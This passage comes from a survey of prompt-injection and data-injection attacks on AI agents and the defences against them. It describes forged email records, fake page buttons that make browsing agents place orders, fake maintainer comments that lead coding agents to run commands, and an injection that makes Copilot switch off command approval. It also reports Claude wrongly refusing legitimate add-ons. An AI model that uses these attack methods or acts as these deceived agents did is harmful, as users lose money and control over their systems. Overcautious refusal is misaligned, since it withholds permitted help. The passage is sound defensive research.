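Narisetty's group attacked the part of Progent that is easiest to fool, the model that updates the rules. This adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. The agent and the rule-updating model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On average over three runs, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

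Making the adaptive attack's request sound harmless also made it less forceful, so the agent may have been less likely to follow it. That, rather than Progent's rules, may explain why the attack did worse. The test used one handwritten template and eight user tasks from each of three sets. In one set, no attack worked even on the undefended agent. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

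*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger test on ten defences. A language model wrote an injection and revised it over six rounds, given only the number of times it had succeeded. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, this raised the success rate from zero to 28.0% for PIGuard, a filter, and from 2.6% to 6.4% for DRIFT, which checks an agent's actions against a plan. Against Progent, the revised attack succeeded 7.7% of the time, no more often than the fixed attack. This is better evidence than a test with a single template, but the attacks were developed against a version of Progent that used a different model to write its rules, which probably made the attacks weaker.

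The group also sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let a document decide what to do, 63.9% when the document supplied only details such as an amount, and 43.3% when the request specified everything. With Progent or DRIFT, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. One reason is that for requests like "do everything on my to-do list", these systems often allowed only reading, which kept the agent from carrying out the user's items as well as any an intruder had added.

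On AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, Progent's restrictions removed most of the agent's usefulness. Even without attacks, two models each completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

### Checking where a value came from

Newer systems try to block fewer legitimate actions by checking the source of the important details in each call. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent take a detail such as a payment's recipient from the user's request, the user's own protected records, or a source the user named and the software can authenticate. If the user says to follow Alice's email, ROPE can accept an address from an email that verifiably came from Alice, but not from one that a stranger signed with her name. A language model chooses the rules for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code enforces them.

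This lets the agent follow some to-do lists, since it gives authority to a particular author and not to everything the agent reads. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks without attacks, compared with 6.7% for Progent. Attacks against ROPE succeeded 0.3% of the time. ROPE assumes that nobody can forge the sender's identity and that attackers can't alter the user's records.

In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) describe a system that checks where an action is going. It accepts an address from a structured field, such as the sender of an email, but normally not from the email's body, where an attacker can write anything. A language model can reconsider some refusals but can't override an approval. In their tests with three models and four sets of tasks, AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action when SPILLWAY was in use. At least one attack got past Progent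 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set.

Those results overstate how well SPILLWAY works, because its text filter includes a rule for the exact template that the standard attack uses. But it also did well against other attacks, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded less than 1% of the time. The check covers only the destination, so a fooled agent could still send an attacker's text to a legitimate recipient.

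### Filtering the model's answers

Checks can also cover what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model tried to extract them through conversation, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and using the chatbot's replies to improve its attacks.

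Five defences that didn't check the model's answer failed when used alone. The attacker obtained most or all of the secret information after 39 rounds against a filter on incoming messages, 49 against an instruction never to reveal credentials, 84 against delimiters, 247 against instructions that ranked the system prompt above the user's message, and 277 against security rules repeated at the end of the prompt. Only the two set-ups with an output filter, which blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks. The paper reports 15,000 attacks on them, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

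The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact pieces of the system prompt. Both could have missed a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The other defences also did better together than the headline result implies. With all of them in place but no output filter, the chatbot leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the scores were too low for any of those leaks to include a secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

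An output filter is still useful when the developer knows exactly which strings must not get out, because no argument can change what it blocks. But the developer can't list every private fact in a user's mailbox in advance. Deep and colleagues also recommend the simpler precaution of keeping credentials out of the prompt and letting separate software use them.

### Agents that keep what they read

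An injection can keep influencing an agent long after the agent reads it. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on tasks with four rounds of tool use. Attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. An early injection stays in the context for every later decision, which probably explains part of the difference, although the tasks also differed. When separate worker agents processed the tool results and returned only values in a fixed format, the overall attack success rate fell to 2.19%.

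Saved data creates the same problem across sessions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details and on Tuesday to pay it. If the agent saves the attacker's account number as an ordinary note, nothing marks it as untrusted when Tuesday's check runs. SPA saves each value with its label and shows the next day's planner only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". The label lets the check identify the account number as untrusted before any money moves.

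SPA reduced the success rate of one fixed attack to 0.0% on single requests and 0.2% on series of requests. But its label checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% on series. Most of the loss occurred because legitimate actions, such as paying a genuine invoice, often depend on untrusted data. This problem also limits CaMeL.

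### Who approves the exceptions?

In practice, the user usually has to approve such a payment. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which untrusted data has to lead to an action the deepest open problem for these defences. Progent's 6% suggests that users need not be asked for approval very often, but an attacker can still try to deceive them when they are. In the example with Alice's list, the legitimate request for Slack access and the attacker's request for email access would both look like new permissions needed to finish the job.

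Approval also fails if the agent can switch it off. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Text in a source file or bug report could make the agent edit a settings file to turn off approval for commands, and then run the attacker's command. This breaks Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check.

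Their system, Argus, puts the check in the operating system, which handles a program's requests to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. An agent can't avoid the check by choosing a different tool or changing a setting in its own software. Yet Argus blocked only 74.1% of attacks on average across four models. It still has to decide whether opening a file or connecting to a server is part of what the user wanted, and the operation alone often doesn't show that.

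### Limits in everyday products

Some companies avoid many of these decisions by limiting what an agent can do from the start. One way is to remove any one part of the combination that made EchoLeak possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Meta's Rule of Two, published in 2025, covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. The rule would apply to the agent that paid for a fake licence, even though that attack didn't require leaking private data. It is easier to follow than a system of labels, but an ordinary email assistant has all three abilities once it can reply to messages.

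OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, restricts how data can get out. For example, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages. A saved page can still mislead the model, but the model can't then leak a secret by requesting an address on the attacker's server.

Google's Chrome browser keeps more of its agent's abilities and uses a second model to check each proposed action against the user's goal. This checker receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. The checker is still a language model making a judgement, and an attacker may be able to influence the description through the action itself. Chrome also asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as payments, but the user then has to notice if an account number is wrong.

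## What can untrusted content still do when its instructions are ignored?

A model that ignores every instruction in an email may still pay an invoice into the wrong account, because the attacker only has to mislead the model about the invoice.

Attacks of this kind now work far better than planted instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested both on an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence. Planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, and forged data 49.1%.

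### Data that passes for trusted data

An email reaches a model as a record with named fields. The email service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the body and can put anything in it. Choi and colleagues call what the service supplies trusted data, $T$, and what outsiders write untrusted data, $U$. The user's instructions are $I$, and the attacker's text is $A$. In an ordinary injection, the model $M$ responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

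$$M(I,\; T,\; U + A) \approx M(I + A,\; T,\; U)$$

In a data injection, it responds almost as if that text were part of the trusted data:

$$M(I,\; T,\; U + A) \approx M(I,\; T + A,\; U)$$

The left side is the same in both formulas because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part. The right side shows what the model wrongly treats that text as.

A stranger can write an email whose body contains what looks like the end of one email record and the start of another from Alice. It is still one email, with the stranger's address in the sender field. When researchers tried this on ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to a mailbox, and asked who had sent the message, both named the forged sender. If an assistant makes this mistake, telling it to act only on Alice's emails doesn't protect the user from the stranger's email.

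### Why a model misreads what a parser reads correctly

Ordinary software splits such a record into fields with a parser, a program that follows exact rules. In JSON, a common format for these records, quotation marks show where a piece of text begins and ends. The software puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the email's body, so the parser treats the mark as part of the text and doesn't process the forged record as a real one.

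A language model has no such rule. It infers the structure from how the text looks, much as it infers a role from style, and a quotation mark with a backslash still looks like a quotation mark. The imitation doesn't have to be close. Against GPT-5.2, forged JSON records succeeded 41.8% of the time with the backslashes, 38.8% with dollar signs in place of the quotation marks, and 35.8% with round brackets in place of curly ones. Whether the fake record was complete mattered more than whether it used the right symbols. Across the six models tested, complete records succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time, while fake fields that didn't form a record succeeded 11.8 to 20.0% of the time.

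The same models did worse on web pages, where attacks succeeded between 33.3% of the time (against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and 100% of the time (against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini). A browsing agent often receives a page as a numbered list of buttons and text, and the attacker adds a fake button to it. The software doesn't escape the symbols used in this list at all, so the fake button can look exactly like a real one. The web rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attacks and is less precise than it looks.

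### A product review that places an order

Choi and colleagues also attacked finished products. On a test shopping site, they posted a review containing a line that looked like a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, to summarise the reviews, the agent tried to open the rest of the review by clicking on that number, and the software clicked "Buy Now". Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser made the same mistake. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first, but didn't specify which button it was about to click.

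Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an outsider's command after mistaking it for a maintainer's. The user had told the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a discussion. An outsider had posted a comment there containing a fake second comment, apparently by a maintainer, that recommended the command. The agents asked the user before running it, but Claude Code's request appeared to confirm the forgery by describing the command as the maintainer's suggestion.

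The description of a code change could also mislead the same three agents about their own past actions. It contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and receiving harmless code. The agent approved the harmless code and merged the real change, which it had never opened, unlike an AI reviewer that sees the code but accepts a contributor's false assurances about it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. Forkast, a news site, reported that none of the flaws had received a CVE number, the kind of public identifier that EchoLeak got. Choi, the lead researcher on *Agent Data Injection*, wrote in a later post that the review attack still worked on Claude's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8.

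### Which defences stopped forged data

The group then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested them on an agent with various defences. The benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any of these defences.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
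| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then acts | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates planner and reader | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

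The filter caught about a third of the planted instructions but none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck did little better because the agent's actions fit the request. It flagged 14 attacks, but for 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the forged data.

The defences that did better either limited where a value could go or made the forgery harder to write. Progent blocked an attack when one of its rules happened to cover the forged value. A bug weakened CaMeL's normal mode by removing the label when the reader extracted a value, so the policies treated the value as trusted. Its strict mode stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

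Random field names reduce task completion much less, to 83.3%. The software adds a fresh code of six random characters to each name, such as "sender", and an attacker who writes the email beforehand can't know the code. OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas resisted the fake button because it numbers page elements in a similar way. The method fails when the agent reads a whole list at once. If a user asks for the total of all transactions, the agent may include a fake transaction even though its field names lack the code.

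Deleting every symbol that could pass for structure also lowered the attack's success rate, to at most 3% on JSON. But this damaged web addresses and file names, which contain the same symbols, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

The gap between 0.7% and 50.0% is partly because developers have had years to train models against instruction injections like AgentDojo's, whereas data injection was new to these models. Training against data injection might narrow the gap, as training helped against instruction injection. Checks in ordinary code have an advantage because code that reads the sender's address from the real field never processes the forged one.

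### False claims that need no forgery

An attacker can mislead a model with false claims in an ordinary document, without forging a field. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2025, summarised in *TRIS*, 2026) targets assistants that, like Copilot, search a collection of documents. Each planted document repeats the expected question, so that the search returns it, and includes text that supports the false answer. With five such documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

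A single fabricated document may be enough to make a model accept a false claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gave models ten search results and varied how many were fabricated. The models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one result supported it, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did. Nine genuine results help little if none of them addresses the claim, as may often happen when the claim is about an invented event.

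A false page can mislead an agent even if no attacker wrote it. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to health questions with and without Google Search. When search changed the answer, it usually made the agent more willing to accept a risky treatment, often because the agent had found anecdotal blogs. The paper also ran controlled tests that inserted one unreliable website into real search results. The most vulnerable set-up failed 90.5% of the time, according to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). False claims that were hard to verify did the most damage.

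### Recommendations for sale

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether planted pages could make an agent recommend a particular product or service. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and put the planted pages at the top of the search results. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's choice.

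| What the attacker planted | Average success across 13 models | Success against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false claim in the search preview only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

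Gemini 3 Flash ignored the hidden instructions but accepted the hidden false evidence. Both were in the same invisible parts of the same pages, so the difference comes from the content. Most of the other models ignored both, and only visible false evidence had much effect on them.

Overall rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude often said that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the other pages. But its suspicion also led to mistakes when the group asked for help installing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. With no attack present, Claude treated OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost matched Claude on the main test, answered those ten questions well. But when the group planted three pages praising a nonexistent add-on, it gave the user the install command every time.

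An attack that fails to win a recommendation can still slant the answer. The researchers had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim compared with the answer to the same question without an attack. When the fake authority and its citing pages failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15.0% of cases. Some of those shifts are noise, since answers vary anyway. But the hidden instructions, which almost never worked, came with a shift of that size in only 2.5% of their failures, so the planted pages probably caused most of the 15.0%.

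Users would have trouble noticing such a shift, because they see only one answer. Asking the model to check its own answer doesn't help much either. On questions about consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside model with no information about the attack rated them at 0.30.

### Why a useful summary can't be immune

Computer security has a name for complete immunity to untrusted input. A system has noninterference, an idea that *PerMIT* (2026) traces to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, if changing the untrusted input can't change the output. For a trusted input $t$ and any two untrusted inputs $u$ and $u'$,

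$$f(t, u) = f(t, u')$$

A summariser with noninterference would be useless because it would return the same text for every email. If the supplier's email promised delivery on Friday instead of Tuesday, the summary should change. The same is true of any ranking, translation or search that depends on what outsiders wrote. Since a useful summary has to depend on the email, a false date in the email will influence it too.

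Developers can still require noninterference for part of a system, as CaMeL does for the agent's plan, but even this is often too strict for an agent that has to react to what it finds. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference for protecting secrets in FIDES, because an agent could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading something private. FIDES tracks where data goes directly, but not what an outsider could infer from the order of the agent's actions. Garby and colleagues allow exceptions through a single operation, "endorse", which lets a program treat an untrusted value as trusted, and they propose two restricted versions of it.

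*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker goal, that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of a text that are relevant to the task. An assistant that ranks job applicants, for example, should give the same ranking whether or not a CV contains hidden text that flatters its author. This seems a good standard for judgements, but it doesn't cover false claims. A false delivery date is relevant to a summary of the supplier's email, and an invented qualification in a CV is relevant to the ranking, so an agent could meet the standard and still be wrong about both.

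### How much fits through a narrow answer

If a text has to influence the agent, a developer can at least limit how much. A quarantined reader that may give only $N$ different answers can pass on at most

$$C = \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

This quantity is called the channel capacity, and *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes using it to find leaks in software. A yes-or-no answer passes one bit. A score from 0 to 10 passes about 3.5 bits, and a ten-digit account number about 33. A free-text field of 200 letters and spaces could pass about 950 bits, enough for a complete set of instructions.

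*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this principle. Each agent's reader could pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In the shopping agent, the reader turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. In the calendar agent, it turned a stranger's emails into a list of fixed time slots.

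The restriction stopped injections from working on all three agents. Without it, they had succeeded 31.7% of the time against the shopping agent, 63.0% against the calendar agent and 98.9% against the software repair agent. The restriction did not measurably worsen the performance of the shopping and calendar agents. But the repair agent, running GPT-5.2, fixed only 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% when it could read the bug reports. Its reader could pass on the type of bug, a file and some line numbers, but not the user's explanation of what had gone wrong.

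The zeros cover only attacks that give the agent a new task. Jacob and colleagues say that a deceptive report could still make the reader pass on misleading values that, for example, point the repair agent to the wrong file. The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad they are. If the planner checks whether the department head has approved a refund, one false bit is enough to get it paid. With thirty-three bits, an attacker can send an invoice payment to any account they choose.

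A document's author also gains influence with each question the agent asks about it. Ten yes-or-no questions give the author a choice of 1,024 combinations of answers. The planner therefore needs to ask few questions and let no single answer decide anything important. The shopping agent limited the effect of any one review by taking the median score across all reviews. If five reviews score 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8, the median is 8, and it stays at 8 if an attacker changes one of them to 0. An attacker who writes three of the five can set the median to any score.

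### When do other sources help?

Checking a claim against other sources works only if their errors are independent. Suppose a supporting page is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent pages then multiply the odds that the claim is true by $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$. If two of the pages are copies of the third, the three together multiply the odds by only 3. If one person wrote all three and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the odds don't change.

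Models seem to discount copies of a page, but not different-looking pages by the same author. When Chen and colleagues planted the same fake institution's page once, twice or three times, the attack succeeded about equally often against Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages looked like different sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Placing the fakes at the top or the bottom of the results made no significant difference. An attacker therefore gains by writing a news article, an institute's page and a forum post, which a language model can produce in minutes.

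Automatic filters can make the same mistake. *RAGSentinel* (2026) measures how each retrieved document changes a model's internal state, finds the direction most of them push it, and removes the outliers. This method needs no list of known attacks, but it relies on most of the documents being genuine. If five of eight documents were planted, it would remove the three genuine ones.

Searching again may not help either if the attacker has prepared for it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* notes that agents often dilute the effect of a single planted page when they follow up on a claim. But it also cites an attack called Breadcrumbing, which adds one entry to the results of every search the agent makes. These entries all support the same claim, and the attack succeeds much more often than a single planted page.

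These experiments assume that the attacker's pages reach the search results, and on many topics they wouldn't. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested this by publishing help pages for 56 coding problems on the public web. A coding agent using Bing found the right page in 46 cases and followed it in 43. The advice was genuine, so following it wasn't a mistake, but the test shows that someone can reach an agent through a new website without controlling the search engine. In the other ten cases, similar pages ranked higher. Obscure topics are therefore probably the easiest to poison, and they are also where an agent has the fewest honest sources to compare.

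Checking a claim against another source helps most when the attacker can't write to that source. A company can compare the account number on an invoice with the one in its own records, or call the supplier on a number it already had. The models that Zscaler tested on the fake DeBank site rejected it when they could see the real one. The source has to be one the agent had before it read the suspicious text, because a fraudulent invoice can also list the attacker's phone number.

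Agents don't reliably make such checks unless someone tells them to. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites. The agents recognised 97% of the scams when asked about them directly, but stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of the runs where they had a task to finish. Two models were explicitly allowed to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs. Adding a sentence to the user's request warning that some sites might be scams raised detection by 25 percentage points across three models and lowered their completion rate on legitimate tasks by 3 points.
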